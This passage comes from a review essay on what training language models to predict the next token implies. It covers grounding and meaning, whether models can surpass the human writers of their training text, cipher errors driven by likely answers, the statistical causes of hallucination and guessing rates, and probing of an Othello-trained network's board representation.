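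Counting sentences in a corpus is an impractical way to apply this test. It would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences to test four-word sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 trained on, and about 10¹⁷ to test ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never seen, and in a toy language with seven utterances, even a model that used only the previous two words did better than counting. But the authors doubted that real models would pass. The equation includes the probability of saying the same sentence twice, which people rarely do, so a model could misestimate that probability badly with almost no effect on its loss.

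Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had already labelled. The scores separated entailment from non-entailment better than chance, and on the general datasets, models with lower loss usually did better. But in theory an entailed sentence should be unlikely because it is redundant, whereas the models gave it a higher probability.

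The way people write seems to explain this. Merrill and colleagues searched several kinds of text for sentences that already followed from the five before them. The share ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles, whereas Gricean speakers would produce well under 0.01%. People repeat themselves for emphasis. One reviewer, who had already complained about a lemon in a beer, added "Not an orange- a lemon." People also finish explanations by stating the conclusion. A speaker model that allows for explanations could produce the reversed result, but it does not yet explain why sentences with "and" and "or" fit the original theory better.

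So the networks had picked up some information about entailment from text, but the experiment can't show exactly what. An entailed sentence often shares words and subject matter with the sentence that entails it, and this alone could raise its probability. The main baseline in the 2024 paper controls for sentence length but not for shared words. Bender and Koller could also reply that entailment connects sentences to one another, not to things in the world. The 2022 paper partly answers this with a more general theorem, that an ideal model encodes every difference in meaning that affects the probability of some text. The theorem gives no method for extracting these differences, and it doesn't cover differences that never affect what anyone writes.

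### What images and tools change

Bender and Koller accept that machines could have grounding, the link from words to things. They write that a system could learn meaning from text combined with photos, or from records of conversations that show whether the speakers succeeded, to the extent that such data reflect what people intended. Most leading chatbots now accept images as well as text, and their developers trained them on pictures paired with words, so they fall outside the original argument, which was about systems that get form alone. A model that has seen thousands of captioned photos of jumping dogs has the information that was missing from the photo example.

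Tools give a model a different kind of link to the world. When a chatbot writes and runs a program, it receives the result as more text, but that text depends on what the program actually does, even if everyone who wrote about such programs was mistaken. Similarly, a thermometer reading depends on the temperature, and a booking system's reply depends on its records. A model can use these results to correct itself during a conversation, and developers can use them in training.

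Bender and Koller think that language learning needs more than text, because children learn words by attending to the same thing as another person. In one study they cite, toddlers learned a new word from someone who was looking at the object with them, but not from someone who spoke from behind a screen. Dutch children who watch German television don't pick up German from it. This is good evidence that children need interaction, but weaker evidence about what a corpus contains, since a network can extract patterns from trillions of words, which no toddler can do.

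Text-only models lack any direct connection between the word "red" and the colour. How much this matters depends on the task. Someone who has only read about Tupelo can answer many questions about it but could not recognize its main street. Unlike a text-only model, though, that person has seen other streets.

### Text as a trace of what produced it

The opposing argument starts from the fact that text has causes. People write "the bridge is closed" mostly when a bridge is closed, so a system that keeps track of bridges can predict such sentences better than one that doesn't. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, argued more generally that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. To compress the statistics of text, he said, a model has to understand "what is it about the world that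 creates this set of statistics".

Sutskever has also used the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the criminal on the last page. If there are five equally plausible suspects, a model that has learned only how such books sound can give the right name a probability of 1/5, which is a loss of 2.3 bits. A model that has followed the clues can have a loss near zero, so training on next-token loss rewards working out who committed the crime.

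Spread over a novel of 100,000 tokens, though, the reward of 2.3 bits is only about 0.00002 bits per token. A network can gain far more by learning spelling, grammar, common phrases and the names of the characters, and a network of limited size may never learn to follow the plot. Sutskever's argument shows that a model of the world helps with prediction, but not how much of such a model a given network will build. Researchers have found models of this kind inside some trained networks, but only by examining the networks themselves.

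### Why the writers' ability is not a ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He was responding to the common view that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the humans who wrote it.

His first example is a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes. The writer could start an entry such as "8633, 89, 97" from the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict them, as in Cao and Vempala's example. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a model that ignores the product and guesses evenly among them has a loss of log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. A model that can factor has no loss. Training therefore rewards a model for getting better at factoring, even though the writer never needed to factor anything.

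Text can be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports how an experiment came out, which the scientists didn't know beforehand. A writer can spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowing that person rather well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a character's errors without being prone to them herself.

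The list of primes also shows that the training task can demand far more than any model learns. A model would still be rewarded for factoring very large numbers, but Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage it. He goes too far when he calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. In the discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed that the two tasks do not differ in this way and said he had only meant to answer the argument about imitation. The commenter also pointed out that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function would reward. This is a fair point, but any limit still has to come from the network,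 the data or the training procedure, and not from the ability of the people who wrote the text.

A model can also have an ability that its output doesn't show. Given the start of a mediocre student's essay, a perfect predictor would continue with more mediocre essay, since a brilliant ending would be a bad prediction. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance, Sutskever answered that one could ask the model what a person with great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, he argued, a good enough network might be able to extrapolate from data about ordinary people. The loss can't guarantee this, because the training text contains nothing by the imaginary person to check the extrapolation against. Sutskever has since become more doubtful about how well models extrapolate, saying in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the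 age of research* (Patel, 2025) that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

A model can also do better than the writers it learned from when their mistakes differ. Suppose each of many writers answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, and their wrong answers vary. A model that exactly matches how often they give each answer assigns the correct one a probability of 0.7. If the program around the model always picks the most likely answer, it will be right every time.

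### People are worse than models at guessing the next token

Even small models overtook people at next-token prediction years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built a website where 60 people read random web text and guessed each token before seeing it. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. A model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

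Training scores the probabilities a model assigns, not just its best guess, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to estimate people's loss. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 participants instead saw two candidate tokens and said how likely each was to be the right one, and the researchers reconstructed an overall score from these comparisons. This requires some strong assumptions, for instance that all the participants have the same probabilities in mind. People again did worse than fairly small models. Part of the gap in the first experiment may come from the odd way software cuts words into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, although that also removed many rare names, which models are good at predicting.

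Other studies suggest that guesses are a coarse measure of what people expect. Psychologists often use cloze tasks, in which people fill in the next word of an incomplete sentence. According to *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), earlier work found that people favour common words and words related to what came before. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) found that model probabilities predict reading effort better than cloze answers do, partly because a few dozen answers can't distinguish an unlikely word from a very unlikely one.

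Models owe much of their advantage over people to memory. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that this advantage may partly reflect how much general knowledge models can store, and *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) makes the case in detail. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. The model is therefore more likely to complete "Elvis Presley was born in" with "Tupelo." It can also look up any earlier word in a long text, which lets it predict a repeated passage almost perfectly. Oh and Linzen report that until about 2022, models that predicted words better also matched human reading times better, but that the relationship has since reversed because models now predict many words much more accurately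 than readers do.

GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, was one of the models that beat people in the study by Shlegeris and colleagues. Bender and Koller had asked a GPT-2 model of the same size to add three and five. So a model can be better than humans at predicting tokens on average and still be unable to add single digits. The average loss combines thousands of skills and mostly measures things other than arithmetic.

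### The mathematics of 2026

By the end of 2026, systems trained on human text had shown that they can surpass the writers, by solving mathematical problems that nobody had been able to solve. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people with heavy help from AIs, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous of these problems.

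The largest single release came on October 6, when OpenAI published 372 results from about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% are full solutions and 27% solve special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so the model was mostly not just searching for lucky exceptions to conjectures. One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says the new proof relies on a bizarre recursive construction unlike the ones researchers had used. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people had understood almost none of the 372 proofs.

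No author of the training text could have written these proofs at the time, so the authors' ability did not limit the systems that produced them. One clear case would have been enough to show this, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* had already described results from before July 2026 as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. The systems did draw on what people had written. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favourite trick of his, from two published papers, in the solutions to two very different problems. Nobody had thought to use it on those problems.

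These results don't show that pretraining alone was enough. The models had also gone through later training, including reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer even if no person wrote it. They also generated a lot of text while working on the problems. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results took between 1 and 20 million tokens, which is enough to try many approaches and discard the bad ones. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a proof checker can then pick it out. The whole system would look far more capable than the model does in a typical attempt.

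People also contributed, at least by choosing the problems. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August. Its announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, says that humans used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. Measuring what pretraining contributed would require giving a base model the same problems, number of tokens and checking as the finished system, then comparing the two. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's model, and the company released its prompts for only ten of the 372 results. The results do show that later training and a long search could overcome any human-level limit that pretraining left in these models.

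## Which errors does the training objective predict?

Someone who knows that developers trained a model to predict text can foresee some of its mistakes without testing it. Language models tend to replace a correct but unlikely answer with a wrong but more likely one. They also tend to make up details about people and things that rarely or never appeared in their training text. These two predictions are the best evidence that "next-token predictor" is informative as a description of how a model was trained. But both depend on the training text as well as the objective, and later training can make both kinds of mistake much rarer.

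### Predictions from the training task

Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again months later. A biologist would therefore expect them to have good spatial memory, and on memory tests they do beat scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models. It describes the problem they were trained to solve as predicting the next word of internet text using a neural network.

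They derived three predictions from this. Models should do better on tasks that are common in the training text than on rare tasks that are no harder. Models should also do better when the right answer is likely text, and sometimes when the question is likely text, though this last effect should be weaker. The predictions are bold because they also cover tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability ought to make no difference.

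A shift cipher is a task of this kind. It moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". People on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers, while most of the other 24 shifts are rare. The rule is the same for every shift and every message, so a program that follows it decodes nonsense as reliably as familiar sentences.

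The prediction about common tasks is easy to justify, because neural networks generally do better with more examples. The prediction about likely questions has a similar basis, since a model has probably seen the encoded form of "time" more often than that of "emit". The prediction about likely answers is less obvious.

### How a common wrong answer can beat a rare right one

One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" When GPT-4 decoded it from rot-13, it wrote "own" instead of "owl". The two words also differ by one letter in rot-13, where "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja".

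McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | encoded text) ∝ P(encoded text | answer) × P(answer)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the answer as a piece of text before anyone looks at the encoded message. The other factor on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well the encoded message fits that answer. For a model that knew the cipher perfectly, "owl" would have a likelihood of 1 and "own" a likelihood of 0, so the prior would not matter. A real model's knowledge of the cipher is imperfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it comes to this:

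| Answer | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "own" (wrong) | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.000005 |
| "owl" (right) | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.0000009 |

The encoded text fits "owl" 18 times better than "own", but "own" is 100 times more common in that position, so the wrong answer is about 5.6 times as probable as the right one. If the model learned the cipher better and the likelihood of the encoded text given "own" fell to 0.005, "owl" would be 1.8 times as probable as "own".

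A model should therefore favor common text most on tasks it has learned badly, and GPT-4's errors fit this prediction. Its rot-13 answers differed from the right ones by an average of only 3.4 single-character changes. With a shift of 10, which is rare, the average was 68.4, and many of the answers were famous sayings. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

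McCoy and colleagues' argument is about the problem the model has to solve (David Marr's computational level). Many different mechanisms could solve it, and they do not claim that a model calculates a prior and a likelihood and multiplies them. The argument also doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time. A diffusion model that learned from the same text and filled in the whole sentence at once would face the same choice between "owl" and "own".

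### What GPT-4 got wrong

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, acronyms, counting and sorting. To vary the probability of the answer, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally they shuffled the result into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In the first three rows of this table the answer becomes less likely, and in the others the task becomes rarer:

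| Task | Likelier case | GPT-4's accuracy | Less likely case | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Shuffled words | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Shuffled words | 28% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
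| Applying a formula | 9/5 × x + 32 | 33% | 7/5 × x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no particular use. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it.

To test whether reverse order is harder in itself, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 sort numbers. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reverse order itself was not the difficulty.

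Counting showed the same pattern. Asked to count a list of 29 letters, GPT-4 answered 30, a number that people write much more often. For lists of up to 100 items, its accuracy depended more on how common the number was than on how large it was. As predicted, the likelihood of the question had a smaller effect than the likelihood of the answer. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences into rot-13 and 11% of unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no clear difference.

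Some results fit these predictions less well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text the researchers searched, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from that web text. GPT-4 also sometimes put words from the instructions into its answer. For example, it decoded "This decision" as "This decryption", although "decision" is the more common word.

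The objective explains some of these effects better than others. Almost any learner does better on tasks it has practiced, and people recite the alphabet faster forwards than backwards for the same reason. Predicting that GPT-4 would fail with a shift of 2 also requires knowing which ciphers people write about, which the phrase "next-token predictor" doesn't convey. The preference for likely answers has more to do with the objective. Pretraining rewards a model for giving likely text a high probability, whereas training a network only to decode random strings of letters would not reward a preference for English.

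### Reasoning models and newer tests

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on the rot-13 cipher still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Even the 47% was close to GPT-4's best result.

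o1 mostly did as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from second letters correctly 99.9% of the time. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy to show a difference, so they made some harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again did better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded shift ciphers better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only when the decoded sentence was unlikely.

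OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens. On all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones, despite nearly equal accuracy. The researchers take the extra tokens as a sign of difficulty. The tokens could also come from sensible checking, since a decoded message like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" looks like a mistake.

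McCoy and colleagues say that both findings support their approach. They attribute the improvement to training for reasoning and the remaining gap to the model's probable origin in next-word prediction. This explanation is plausible, but it would have fitted a larger or smaller gap equally well. When a model has gone through several kinds of training, the approach can predict the direction of each one's effect but not its size.

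In December 2024, Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training, for *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025). When it could write out its working, GPT-4o correctly decoded every English text with a shift of 3, but only 28% of texts made of nonsense words. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the English texts and 32% of the nonsense ones. Part of this gap may come from the unusual tokens that nonsense words break into, which McCoy and colleagues had controlled for. In another version, GPT-4o first had to write out a table of which letter stands for which. Its tables were almost always right, but with a shift of 6, the text it wrote next was right only 10% of the time for English words and never for nonsense words.

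Published tests of this kind seem to stop with models from 2024, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in the leading models of 2026. Those models could decode a cipher by writing and running a short program, a remedy McCoy and colleagues had suggested. By the Bayesian argument, a model should still somewhat favor likely answers when it is unsure and cannot use such a program. This might happen when it copies an unusual name from a blurred scan.

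### Is the right answer there but overridden?

An error should be easy to fix if the prior merely overrides a right answer that the model has already worked out, but removing the prior would not help if the model never worked out the answer. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) investigated this in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*. One of the model's mistakes makes overriding seem plausible. Asked to decode "jogjefm" with a shift of 1, it correctly listed the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then wrote "infield" instead of "infidel".

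The researchers first looked for the prior inside the network. They asked the model to guess the answer to a cipher question before it had seen the encoded word, and recorded which words it favoured. They then gave it real questions and used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the internal state at an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest at that layer. Most layers matched the blind guesses on either nearly all the questions or hardly any, so the prior seems to affect only some layers.

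Next they tried two ways of eliciting the right answers. In one, they added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. In the other, they lightly fine-tuned a single layer and tested it only on answers that had not appeared in the fine-tuning examples.

| Llama 3's accuracy | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
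| After fine-tuning one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added instruction is the clearer evidence because it contains no information about how to count or form acronyms. On those two tasks, the model evidently had an ability it often didn't use. The instruction made little difference on the cipher.

Fine-tuning helped on all three tasks, but the thousands of examples could have taught the model new skills instead of uncovering ones it already had. Zhang and colleagues reply that fine-tuning helped much less with multiplication and with writing out a given number of letters, where all the answers are rare and the prior has little influence. After fine-tuning, the model's wrong counts also no longer tended to be multiples of ten, and errors were simply more common for longer lists. This suggests that fine-tuning weakened the prior, but it may have had other effects too.

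The researchers' third method was to train probes to read the right answer from the model's internal activity. It failed, with accuracy falling to about zero on answers the probes had not seen in training. The probes had mostly memorized their examples, so their failure doesn't show that the model lacked the information. Overriding is therefore a good explanation for some of the counting and acronym errors, but for the cipher errors the evidence for it comes mainly from fine-tuning.

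### Similar errors in people

People also let plausibility influence their judgments about logic. Many accept the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers, because the conclusion is true, even though the argument is invalid. Psychologists call this belief bias. Proofreaders make a mistake similar to GPT-4's when they read the word that ought to be there instead of the one on the page.

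*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 42 open models on everyday reasoning problems. The models' preferences between answers predicted which problems people got right. When a model's preference was stronger by one standard deviation, people's accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher for one of Google's Gemma 4 models. The result barely changed after controlling for how common the wording was.

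People also make errors that follow plausibility, and nobody trained them on next-token loss, so these errors are not unique to systems with that training. Any system that relies on expectations when it is unsure will make some of them. The resemblance might also arise because the models picked up human habits of reasoning from text that people wrote. People do seem to apply a rule more widely than GPT-4 does once they know it. Someone who can decode a message whose letters are shifted by 3 can normally also decode one with a shift of 2.

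### Facts that appear only once

In the cipher task, the encoded text determines the right answer, but a model asked for an obscure person's birthday may have nothing to work it out from. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

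Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements even if everything in the training text is true. Suppose the text contains ten statements about birthdays: five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different obscure person's. The singleton rate is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, here 2 in 10. This is roughly the chance that the next statement from the same source would be about someone new, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Any of the ten statements could equally well have come last, and the last one would have introduced a new person only if it was one of the two singletons.

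A base model learns to match its source, so about 20% of the birthday statements it has to complete will be about someone it has never read about. Names don't reveal birthdays, so it can only guess among 365 dates, and it will nearly always be wrong. A model with a good memory might get both singletons right, since each of those birthdays appears once in the training data. The singletons are used to estimate how many facts are missing from the data altogether.

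The theorem makes this precise for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. With N training statements, a singleton rate of s and E possible wrong answers to each question, the following holds at least 99% of the time:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With ten statements, the third term is far greater than 1, so the bound is useless. With a billion statements about birthdays, where E is 364, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point. If the singleton rate is 20%, the minimum error rate is then about 19% minus δ.

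The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to its high-probability statements with how often those statements occur in the source. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability overall could lower its loss by rescaling their probabilities. The bound therefore applies to well-trained base models. A system that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated in this sense and would have a very high loss.

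Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. In word-pair models trained on facts about films, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50% as the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%. They also fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training made one transformer overconfident about those examples and cut its hallucinations by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, repetition cut hallucinations by only 8 to 10%, and only when it came at the start of training. The loss function stayed the same throughout, so the frequency of facts in the data had a large effect of its own.

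Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to fitting the model to the distribution of text, and stress that their theorem does not involve next-token prediction. They add that, from a statistical point of view, it matters little that language models complete text word by word, since people also speak one word at a time. Both errors that the training reading predicts therefore depend on the model having learned to match human text, and a model that learned this without predicting one token at a time should make them too.

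Other false answers have different causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to the model's limitations rather than to missing facts, because DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### Why some models guess far more than others

Developers can train a chatbot to say that it doesn't know someone's birthday instead of making one up, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than not answering. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined work this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold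 of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for not answering. Guessing then improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) uses a score of this kind, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. It also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering in part, on the questions it doesn't get right. In late 2026 this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In September, Artificial Analysis reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an earlier set of questions. At these rates, if each model failed to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, Argon would give one or two wrong answers and Astra about 20.

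The theorem can't explain this spread, because it gives a minimum error rate for a calibrated base model, and these are finished products whose developers could train them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues cite measurements OpenAI published in 2023, in which the base version of GPT-4 gave probabilities on multiple-choice questions that closely matched how often it was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. A base model can therefore have useful information about its own uncertainty, which later training may use or degrade.

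A model that guesses less doesn't necessarily know more. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had recorded on the test, but it guessed more than other leading models. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, had a guessing rate of 8% in late 2026, one of the lowest of any model.

Rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. DeepLearning.AI's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports rates of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test's questions changed in October 2026, so these older figures are not strictly comparable with the newer ones, but the change is unlikely to explain most of Google's drop from 88% to 4%.

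Differences in how often models guess most likely come from later training, though outsiders can't confirm this because companies also change their models' size and training text between versions. The models that guess most and those that guess least were all pretrained to predict the next token, so knowing this would not have helped anyone predict which would guess more.

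## Can the learned mechanism be deduced from the training objective?

Someone who knows a network's training objective and data can sometimes predict what information the network will keep track of, but rarely how it calculates its predictions. Researchers have learned about the calculations mainly by examining trained networks, and several of their findings contradict the process reading. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call it the "Re-description Fallacy" to treat "it predicts the next token" or "it multiplies matrices" as an answer to questions about mechanism.

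### A network that saw only Othello moves

Othello is a two-player board game played on an 8 × 8 grid. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and a single move can change many of those colours.

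In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, such as D6, and the network was never given the rules, a picture of the board or the colours of the discs. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, they trained another network without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate was only 0.02%.

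A network might manage this with many rules of thumb about which squares tend to follow which. Li and colleagues tested whether it tracked the board by training probes to predict from its internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe with an extra layer got over 25% wrong on an untrained network.

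The researchers then edited the network's internal representation of the board. They chose one disc, adjusted the activity until the probe's output changed to the other colour, and let the network finish its calculation. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well in positions that can't arise in a legal game, so the network was not simply recalling similar games.

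Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code in the same network. They trained linear probes to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, rather than black from white. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%. The code makes sense in hindsight, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Li and colleagues had looked for black and white and concluded that the code was nonlinear "in an essential way". With the simpler code, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer, and the network's moves changed as reliably as before.

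The process reading is therefore false of this network. The network computes the state of the board, which never appears in its input, from the list of moves before it computes probabilities for the next one. Training produced the board code because it improved predictions, so in that sense the network computes the board only in order to predict the next token. But it still does more than work out which token tends to follow which.

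The network probably uses more than one method at once. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appeared. A simpler method may be enough by then, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it was still using the board.

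### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe may be computing part of the result itself instead of reading it all from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises this concern about the probes of Li and colleagues, since a nonlinear probe might calculate the board from the moves. The poor results on an untrained network are evidence against this, and the success of linear probes is stronger evidence, because a weighted sum can do very little calculation.

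Even a linear probe may be detecting something simpler than the property it is meant to detect. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each probe with a baseline given only simple information about the input. For Othello, the baseline used who placed each disc but did not calculate which discs had flipped. It got 80% of squares right, while a linear probe for black and white got 74%, so that probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99%, well above the 81% the baseline got with those labels.

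The same comparison weakens some well-known claims about language models and supports others. Earlier probes trained to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activity of a Llama 2 chatbot were right 94 to 98% of the time. Garg found that a classifier that used only short sequences in the text of the conversation was right 92 to 98% of the time, so the probes may have been detecting little more than the user's wording. By contrast, probes for whether a statement is true, after training on comparisons between numbers, correctly judged 97% of statements about Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that used only the wording did no better than chance.

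A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents it. On the mainstream philosophical view they describe, a pattern of activity represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, affects behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and can be wrong. A probe provides evidence only for the first of these conditions. The Othello edits also provide evidence for the other two, because they change the network's moves to suit a board that differs from the real one.

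A failed probe is only weak evidence that a network lacks the information, since the probe may test for the wrong feature. The linear probes for black and white failed on a network that did encode the board linearly.

### Accurate predictions from incoherent maps

Edits can show that a network uses a map or a board, but neither edits nor a high rate of legal moves can show that the map is accurate everywhere or useful for anything else. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that gives every column a probability of 1/7 in every position suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules if it gets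 the set of permitted next tokens exactly right after every possible sequence, but a model that gets it nearly right may have recovered almost none of them.

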